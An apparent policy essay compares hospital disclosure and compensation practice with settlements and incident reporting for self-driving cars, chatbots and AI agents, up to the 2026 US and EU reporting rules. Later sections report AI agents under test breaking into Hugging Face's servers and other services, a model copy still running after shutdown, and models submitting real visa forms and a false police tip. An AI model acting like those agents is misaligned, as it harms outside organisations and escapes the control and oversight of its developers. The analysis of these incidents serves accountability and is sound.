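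Mayer notes in *A systems approach to communication and resolution program implementation* that such programmes remain the exception in hospitals despite wide support from patients. MedStar Health introduced one across ten hospitals in April 2014, partly to test whether an approach developed at teaching hospitals would work in community ones. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, write that honesty has been hard to make a reliable practice, even after 25 years of effort. They attribute this partly to a natural tendency to minimise one's mistakes and hope the problem will go away. If they are right, removing the legal risk would remove only some of the reluctance to disclose mistakes.

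### The National Practitioner Data Bank

Mandatory disclosure of payments could also discourage people from paying. This possibility applies to the register that Ho and Liu used, the National Practitioner Data Bank, which Congress created in 1986 and which opened in 1990. Anyone who pays a malpractice claim on behalf of a doctor or other licensed health worker must report it within 30 days, however small the sum. Hospitals must check the register before they allow a doctor to practise there, and every two years afterwards. Members of the public can't look up a doctor by name.

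The law says that a payment doesn't create a presumption of malpractice, but doctors still dislike having an entry in the National Practitioner Data Bank. Suppose a patient brings a weak claim that would cost $60,000 to fight, and would accept $20,000 to drop it. The insurer would like to settle, but the doctor would then have a permanent record that future employers will see, and many malpractice policies let the doctor refuse. The Data Bank therefore gives doctors a reason to block settlements that would save their insurers money.

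A 2003 study by Teresa Waters and colleagues compared claims from before and after the Data Bank opened. Doctors and their insurers became less likely to settle, especially for payments below $50,000. The lost settlements seemed to be mostly in cases where negligence was doubtful, so the researchers thought the Data Bank might have made the system more efficient by discouraging payments on weak claims. The Data Bank covers the whole country, so they had no doctors outside it to compare with, and other changes in the 1990s may explain part of the shift.

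The Data Bank seems to have most discouraged small payments to people whose legal claims were uncertain. Ex gratia payments by AI developers would often fit that description.

Hospitals and doctors also found ways to pay without an entry in the Data Bank. If a hospital settles in its own name and the patient drops the doctor from the claim, nobody has to report the doctor. Critics call this the corporate shield. Ho and Liu cite a comparison with other sources that found roughly 20% of payments missing from the Data Bank. Michigan usually settles in the hospital's name, so reports on its individual staff are rare. Kachalia and colleagues describe this as common at hospitals that employ their own doctors, and say that Michigan still keeps and reports full claims histories where the law requires it.

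It makes sense for the institution to take responsibility under a disclosure programme, because most medical harm comes from failures in a team or a system. Doctors are also more willing to admit an error if the admission won't follow them to their next job. But hospitals elsewhere then learn less about the doctor. Michigan's programme may have given patients more information but sent less to the national register.

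The earliest and most generous payments are the most likely to leave no record, because the law covers only payments that follow a written claim or demand. A hospital that finds its own error, tells the patient and pays before the patient asks for money in writing doesn't have to report the payment. A federal appeals court decided in 1993 that doctors who pay out of their own pockets don't have to report either.

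AI regulators could avoid both problems by requiring firms to report harm whether or not anyone pays compensation. Developers then couldn't avoid reporting by refusing to pay or by paying early.

### How far the hospital evidence applies to AI developers

Some of what worked at Michigan isn't specific to medicine and would transfer easily to AI developers. A developer could investigate before deciding whether to pay, give people the same explanation whether or not it compensates them, and send what it learns to the engineers who can fix the system.

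Harm from AI would be much harder to detect than harm in hospitals. Nurses and doctors see their patients, write notes about them and often notice an injury before the patient complains. A chatbot developer has conversation logs but usually doesn't know what the user did next. A deployer that screens job applicants or benefit claims may know the outcome without knowing that it was wrong. Most disclosure programmes start with a report from someone who was present, and AI developers often have nobody present when the harm occurs.

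Harm caused by AI may also be harder to explain than harm in a hospital. Hospital investigators can interview everyone in the operating theatre and compare what they did with accepted practice. A developer may be able to show exactly what its model produced and still not know why. Its staff might have to apologise to a family without being able to fully explain what happened, and the experiments didn't test how people react to an apology like that.

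Hospitals also have a continuing relationship with many of the people they hurt. An injured patient may need months of further treatment, often at the same hospital, which therefore gains from keeping the patient's trust. An AI firm's position is most similar when the injured person is a paying subscriber, and least similar when that person never chose to use its product and has no reason to care about a relationship with the firm.

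Professional duties also encourage disclosure more in medicine than in software engineering. Doctors have an ethical duty to tell patients about harmful errors and can be disciplined by a licensing board. Software engineers mostly have no equivalent. A doctor who wants to be honest can appeal to a duty that the hospital's lawyers also recognise, whereas an engineer who wants to tell a user about a failure may have only company policy to rely on.

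A hospital error usually injures one patient, but a single fault in an AI model can hurt thousands. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs the US government's hospitals for former soldiers, offers a better precedent for harm on that scale. Its policy requires disclosure after events that affect many patients, whether or not each has a claim, so that they can get any care they need. But a developer that pays the first few people to come forward would set a price for all the others, a problem Michigan seldom had to consider.

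Insurance may be the largest obstacle for small firms. Michigan's health system owns its insurance company and often accepts legal responsibility for its doctors, so the institution that admits fault also keeps the savings when fewer patients sue. A start-up with an ordinary liability policy has to persuade an outside insurer to accept an admission of fault, and that insurer gains nothing when users trust the start-up more.

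## Settlements over self-driving cars and chatbots

Hospital disclosure programmes depend on someone having seen the injury. When a self-driving car hits a person, there is a wreck, a police report and often a passer-by with a phone, so the software company can seldom hide the crash. It can still hide why the car behaved that way. A chatbot company can hide more, because the only full record of a harmful conversation may be on its own servers.

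Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Character.AI have all paid settlements to people who were hurt or bereaved, mostly on confidential terms. These cases therefore test the silence hypothesis more directly than the candour hypothesis.

### Uber's settlement in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Within eleven days, Herzberg's husband and daughter had settled with Uber without filing a lawsuit, on terms that neither side disclosed.

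The cause of the crash became public even though Uber bought a release about as early as a company can. Under the silence hypothesis, it should have stayed obscure, but Uber didn't control the evidence. Tempe police published the car's video within three days, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates some road crashes as well as air crashes, had already sent a team.

In its final report, in November 2019, the Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it ignored her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. They had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the car was driving itself, and had programmed a one-second delay before their system would brake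 hard. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

Engineers would probably have learned less from a trial than from this, but the public might have learned more about what Uber's executives knew, because they would have had to testify. In December 2018 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that a manager named Robbie Miller had emailed executives a few days before the crash to warn that the test cars were repeatedly getting into accidents. No judge or jury ever considered his warning. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, and she is the only person a court has held responsible.

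The Board also counted 37 earlier crashes involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode over about 18 months. In most of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. A regulator could still have learned something from a list of these crashes, but no federal rule required Uber to provide one.

### The federal crash-reporting order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, issued a standing order that closed much of this gap. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a human driver remains responsible. A company must report a serious crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash counts as serious if, for example, it killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved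 a pedestrian or cyclist.

Companies at first had one day to report a serious crash after learning of it. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days and excused them from reporting driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was that a vehicle needed towing.

The order defines notice of a crash to include claims, demands and lawsuits, so an injured person who writes to ask for compensation can trigger the company's duty to report. Nothing in the order cancels that duty if the company then pays. Unlike the National Practitioner Data Bank, the order gives a company no way to avoid reporting by paying early.

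It is harder to establish whether companies kept reporting when they settled privately, because no study seems to have matched crash reports against settlements, and confidentiality clauses would make one difficult. The known failures concern the quality and timing of reports. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted some reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

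The public learns much less than the regulator does. NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can mark parts of them as confidential business information, including the description of what happened. Tesla has done this so often that readers could learn that one of its robotaxis had crashed in Austin in 2025, but not what the software had done. The order also applies only to vehicles, so it doesn't cover chatbots, or AI agents that break into outside systems.

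### What Cruise left out

The most serious known breach of the order involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The robotaxi braked but also hit her. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff at the meetings planned to show the video rather than describe the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging only from another government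 agency.

In their review, Cruise's lawyers at Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence didn't show an intention to deceive. They blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and executives' preoccupation with telling the press that a human driver had caused the accident. But Cruise later admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

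| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended permits to run cars without drivers |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement |

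In May 2024 the press reported that Cruise had settled with the woman, who has never been publicly named, for between $8 million and $12 million. The settlement can't have kept the dragging secret, because the state had already described it when it suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023.

The three financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, perhaps a fifth of what Cruise reportedly paid the woman. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more in lost business. It stopped its driverless service across the country, its chief executive resigned within weeks, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

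This also makes the candour hypothesis a poor fit. Cruise had little hope of avoiding liability to a woman whom rescuers had to free from under its car. It withheld information from regulators because they could take its cars off the road. A rule that let Cruise pay her without admitting liability would not have changed that motive.

### Tesla's settlements and the Benavides verdict

Tesla's history allows a rough comparison between similar cases that settled and one that didn't. In April 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer. He died in 2018 when his car, running on Autopilot, steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla asked the court to keep the amount secret.

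The settlement concealed little about the crash itself, because the Safety Board had published its findings in 2020. The Board found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that Huang was probably distracted by a game on his phone. Tesla was willing to disclose information that helped its case. It had started as a party to the investigation, but the Board removed the company after it published details of the crash that blamed Huang.

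The Board investigates only a small fraction of road crashes. For the rest, a lawsuit may be the only way to find out what the software did. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

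McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family. Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million and went to trial in federal court in Miami. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

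The most revealing evidence was data that the car had recorded around the time of the collision. The plaintiffs wanted this data, but Tesla said it couldn't find it. According to *The Washington Post*, the plaintiffs hired a hacker who recovered the data from the car's hardware, and it showed that the car had sent the data to Tesla's servers shortly after the crash. Tesla denied deliberately withholding anything. The jury's verdict was about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, not whether Tesla hid the data.

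If Tesla had accepted the $60 million offer, it could have asked for confidentiality, and few people would have heard about the missing data. This is the clearest support for the silence hypothesis among the car cases. The public learned how Tesla handles crash data because one family and one survivor could afford to keep going for six years, with lawyers who expected to be paid from the award. The month after the Miami verdict, Tesla settled two more lawsuits over 2019 crashes in California. One, brought by the parents of Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old killed by a Tesla on Autopilot, was close to trial. The verdict had probably raised the amount Tesla would pay to avoid another one.

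### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, used it for about ten months, mostly to talk to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company that runs the app, as well as its founders and Google. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into a sexual relationship and encouraged him to take his own life. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to Tech Policy Press's case tracker.

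In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead but dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally caused emotional distress (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)). She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The company had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the lawsuit. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, a passage that the free-speech group FIRE quotes and criticises in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so her order made no finding about why Sewell died.

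Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee in September 2025 that she still couldn't read her son's last messages because the company claimed they were trade secrets. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and quoted them at length when they sued OpenAI. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Anyone can compare OpenAI's account with the messages in the complaint. In Garcia's case, the company held the record, and she would have needed a court order or the company's consent to see all of it.

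#### The January 2026 settlement

In January 2026 Garcia and the defendants told the court that they had agreed to settle. Conway dismissed the case on 7 January and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the lawsuit (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the founders and Google also settled, and that the same defendants settled four other cases. According to Newsday, the court documents did not give the terms, and judges still had to approve the agreements.

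The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families, said it had settled all the claims it had filed against the company over harm to children. It praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" to make the app safer for teenagers and said the families would keep campaigning for safety in AI design (Legal Newsline). It isn't known whether the company asked for the praise. The families evidently did not promise to stay silent about the subject in general, though they may have agreed not to discuss their own cases.

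The settlement left the main legal questions open. No appeal court has decided whether a chatbot's words count as speech, and no jury has considered whether the app's design caused a death or whether Google is responsible for a start-up whose founders it had hired back. Discovery ended with the case, so the factual record also stopped growing.

Still, much was already public by January, including the complaint, some of the conversations and Garcia's testimony. The company had announced the previous October that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. Publicity and the lawsuits had therefore led to the biggest known safety change before anyone agreed on a payment. If the company had settled with Garcia in the autumn of 2024, before she sued, as Uber did with Herzberg's husband and daughter, other parents would have had much less information. The lawsuits from families in Colorado, New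 York and Texas all came after hers.

### When the payer runs out of money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In a court filing it blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026)). It reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The settlement sums are secret, so it is impossible to judge how far they contributed to the bankruptcy. The company had other troubles, including losing its founders and dozens of other employees to Google in 2024, in a $2.7 billion deal (Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

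A start-up's bankruptcy is an example of the judgment-proof problem. A bankruptcy filing normally suspends lawsuits against the company, and everyone with a claim must submit it by a deadline and share whatever money is left. A family that hasn't yet connected a child's illness with the app will probably miss that deadline. The buyer of a bankrupt company's assets also usually takes them free of old claims, so a new owner may run the same software without being liable for harm it caused earlier. The five settling families were fortunate that Google was among the defendants, because it can afford to pay even if the start-up fails.

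Bankruptcy is also a particular risk for anyone who receives an ex gratia payment. American law allows a bankrupt company's estate to recover money that the company gave away while insolvent, generally within the two years before it filed, if it received nothing of reasonably equivalent value. Settling a genuine claim gives the company value by ending the claim, but a gift with no release attached doesn't, so a family that accepts one from a struggling start-up could in principle have to return it. A settlement payment made in the 90 days before the filing can also be at risk, on different grounds.

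Bankruptcy courts force some disclosure, requiring a company to list its creditors, its recent lawsuits and its larger payments in the weeks before it filed. But Character.AI has treated its most sensitive records as assets, offering its AI models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or licence, with an auction due on 1 December (Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). The conversations include those of 2.1 million minors, and the only publicly named bidder was formed the day before the company chose it (Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

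The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data (Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had any right to the data. Privacy is the main objection, but the conversations are also evidence that would help researchers find out how often the app encouraged self-harm. A buyer that wanted them for training would have no reason to check. A year before the company offered its users' conversations to the highest bidder, a mother couldn't read her son's last messages because they were a trade secret.

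### Tumbler Ridge after the mediation

Unlike the other companies here, OpenAI failed to reach a settlement. The dispute is over why it didn't tell the police when it banned the attacker, Jesse Van Rootselaar, in June 2025, after its safety system had flagged her conversations about gun violence. The plaintiffs allege, but have not proved, that two employees who reviewed the account thought she posed a credible threat of serious harm. OpenAI says it concluded that the threat fell below its threshold for telling the police.

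After the mediation failed, staff of the secondary school and people who were students there on the day of the attack filed 30 lawsuits, adding to seven from victims' families (Chiang 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The Canadian Press reported that Eby called on Altman "to be good to his word" so that the plaintiffs wouldn't have to relive the attack. Later in September, British Columbia sued OpenAI over its failure to alert the authorities (Moon 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The local school district has also sued, and there are now 41 cases.

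#### Where the cases belong

OpenAI first argued that the claims should be heard in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, schools, mental health services and gun laws, and because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California, and that some families might recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful death rules (McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

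That last point could determine how much any future payment costs OpenAI, and therefore what the company could get in return. The province's law mostly compensates relatives for lost financial support, and a 12-year-old provides none. If the cases moved there, the Apology Act would probably keep Altman's letter out of the trial, and a modest offer might exceed anything a court would award some of the parents. Those parents would then have little bargaining power to insist on an explanation as well. A payment well above the legal minimum, however, would be closer to a true ex gratia payment than anything an AI company is known to have paid after a death.

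#### The argument over the chat records

On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to throw out all 41 lawsuits. They argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games, and that they had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had relied on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argued that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's lawyers answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. As far as public reports show, the judge hasn't ruled.

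The free-speech defence resembles the one Conway declined to accept in May 2025. Because Garcia's case settled, no higher court has reviewed Conway's view, and the Tumbler Ridge families have to argue the point from the beginning. The families who settled with Character.AI had no obligation to continue for the sake of later plaintiffs. But people like Stacey bear some of the consequences, much as Lee Castleton did after the Post Office's 2004 settlement.

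McIntyre also reports that OpenAI's lawyers are trying to prevent the release of thousands of messages between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT. The most important factual question is what information the company's reviewers had when they decided not to call the police, and the messages would do much to settle it. They might support OpenAI's account. If the company assessed the threat reasonably, it would gain something from publishing them, but it would also have to consider the privacy of other people mentioned in them and the risk of giving publicity to a killer.

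The breakdown of the mediation has so far produced public allegations and a legal route to the messages, but few established facts. The claims could still end in a settlement, as Garcia's did. More than 20 lawsuits were already pending against OpenAI in June, when Florida became the first American state to sue it (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), and a company facing that many cases has strong reasons to settle any that could set an unfavourable precedent. British Columbia is harder to pay off than a bereaved family because it doesn't need the money urgently and has been asking for the conversations since before it sued. It could make their release a condition of any settlement.

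## AI agents that harmed outsiders, and the reporting rules of 2026

The Tumbler Ridge families are still trying to obtain records that only OpenAI holds. In other incidents that became public in 2026, developers published their own accounts without a lawsuit. In these incidents, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the tests that went wrong. Because the dates are known, the incidents can be used to check the candour hypothesis's assumption that developers keep quiet because they fear liability.

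### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, agents running on those models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset.

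The break-in lasted from about 10 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without knowing whose agents were responsible. In a notice on 16 July, it said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's attention to its agents, and the next day its staff connected them to the break-in. By 21 July OpenAI had notified Hugging Face and published a first account.

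In later updates to that account, OpenAI (2026) said its models had also got into accounts on four other services during the incident, and into a few more during other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners directly. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more detail, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not said when it would publish it. The technical report came out on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, published an independent review the same day.

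Two days from alert to publication is fast, but OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop the tests. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a 64-day sequence, largely from the company's own disclosures. On 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have had access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI made partial fixes. It resumed testing two days later, and the break-in began three days after that. OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July but found one copy still running on 29 July.

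Nguyen and her co-authors argue that investigators should examine these decisions by managers and stop describing the agents as "rogue". OpenAI says the people who handled the July alert didn't know how significant the May observations were.

### Anthropic's visa forms and police tip

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed several smaller incidents in October. In one, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form but instead submitted 20 real, incomplete visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them, and an official said the model hadn't compromised any of the department's systems.

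Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day. The report didn't name the affected systems, and the details came from an official (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, citing Axios).

In July an Anthropic model also sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that the company had taken about two months to detect and report the tip.

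| Incident | When the harm occurred | When the developer noticed | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 10 to 13 July | 19 July, though staff saw warning signs from 26 May | By 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Visa applications | May and August | By 8 October | 8 October | 9 October |
| False police tip | July | Late September | Early October | October |

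### What the affected organisations received

OpenAI's accounts of the incident mention no payment to Hugging Face or anyone else. They do describe how OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the forensic investigation, contributed to its post-mortem, and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to the models' security skills. This help resembles an ex gratia payment made in services rather than money.

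Hugging Face wanted more than that. On 25 July its chief executive, Clement Delangue, wrote that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, and for the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI's August summary doesn't mention the request for computing resources. The technical report partly met the request for details.

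OpenAI couldn't have bought Hugging Face's silence, because Hugging Face had published before OpenAI knew its models were involved. Hugging Face also asked for publication as part of the remedy, as an established company can when it doesn't urgently need cash.

OpenAI contacted the four other services privately and didn't name them in its July notice. If it has since paid any of them in return for confidentiality, outsiders wouldn't know, so the lack of a reported payment is weak evidence that none was made.

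Accounts of the Anthropic incidents don't mention payments either. The State Department seems to have lost little beyond staff time, and the Philadelphia police may have spent some officers' hours on the tip. A developer could easily reimburse these costs, but neither is likely to press for repayment.

Any claim by Hugging Face would also be uncertain. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack by themselves. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, says in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) that developers' liability is unsettled. The EU's new product liability rules wouldn't help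 much, because they don't cover purely financial loss.

### Who must report what

No U.S. federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out of a test and entered someone else's systems, according to Fischer and Presta. The binding rules come from a few states and the EU.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
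| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay |

California defines a critical incident narrowly. Broadly, an incident qualifies if someone dies or is injured because a model was stolen or escaped control, if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance institute GovAI, California officials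 said the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold. New York and Illinois will give developers less time to report but use the same definition, so they probably would not have heard about the incident either. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disrupts critical infrastructure, infringes fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment. The Hugging Face break-in arguably did none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, though it may not have had to. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

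An amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. Developers of such software will probably not have to report serious incidents before then. People harmed by this software depend more on someone else to report the problem than Hugging Face did.

Under the California and EU rules, reports go to government agencies, and a developer doesn't have to tell the organisation that its model harmed. Data breach laws do require notice, but they mostly apply to personal data, and Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed none. So Hugging Face had no clear right under these laws to learn whose agents had broken in.

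### The White House task force

At the end of September 2026 President Trump formed a task force on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence", and signed a nonbinding accord with leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to controls and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, the task force said companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act swiftly to "remedy any and all harm". It added that it would not tolerate late notice or a failure to take responsibility. According to Aydogan, the task force called this a national security obligation but didn't specify any penalties.

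The statement doesn't specify whether a remedy includes money. Read broadly, it calls for developers to make ex gratia payments. But it also calls for them to take responsibility, and a lawyer would worry about a developer doing so publicly. A developer that paid after such a demand could at least argue in a later lawsuit that it was responding to the government, and that the payment is therefore weak evidence of fault.

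At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a system for AI companies to report breaches and other problems. It also started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027 (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It didn't discuss new rules. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on what Hoefer calls control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions nobody asked for and compromises its operator's safeguards. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance asks developers to preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting.

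#### The November advice

On 12 November the task force changed its approach. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, to encourage companies to report. It cites an unnamed official who said that existing standards for regulatory action may be outdated and may discourage information sharing.

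It isn't clear which companies the advice would help. Eastland's Bloomberg report describes it as an incentive for AI companies. According to a summary by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, relayed in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the relief is for companies that are hit by AI-driven attacks and voluntarily report in good faith. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), mentions only providers of critical infrastructure. Such relief would have benefited OpenAI in July if Bloomberg is right, or Hugging Face if the think tank is.

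The advice isn't a rule. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) points out that Reuters described a discussion of possible approaches, and that an existing protection is about to expire. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability for some monitoring and for sharing some threat information, and it lapses on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

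On 3 December the Justice Department issued its own guidance, which creates no new duties. Under this guidance, unplanned behaviour by an AI system doesn't by itself make a company criminally liable, and detecting a problem in time to fix and report it can count in the company's favour (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). On the same day the task force and company leaders agreed that developers would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

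#### What relief from regulators leaves in place

A federal agency can decide not to fine a company, but it can't waive victims' right to sue. State attorneys general and the EU's AI Office can also still act. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would help a plaintiff as much as a safety researcher. The November advice doesn't prevent such a report from being used in court.

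In the worked example of a developer choosing whether to disclose, disclosing and paying had an expected cost of $4.6 million even without a fine, compared with $4.0 million for staying silent. Relief from fines would still leave silence cheaper, because the cost of disclosure comes from the payment and the victim's possible lawsuit.

Relief might make more difference after a break-in than after a death. A bereaved family may have a strong claim for a large sum. Hugging Face's claim is uncertain, so most of the developer's legal risk from reporting may come from regulators and prosecutors, whom the task force is asking to hold back.

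### GovAI's proposals

In a GovAI brief published in September, Zaheed Kara argues that current rules don't ensure that companies report incidents or learn from them. Three of the brief's seven recommendations most directly concern disclosure.

The first is to make near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report the agents' unauthorised internet access in May or the alert in June, before any outsiders were harmed. The October guidance already defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, but developers can ignore the guidance.

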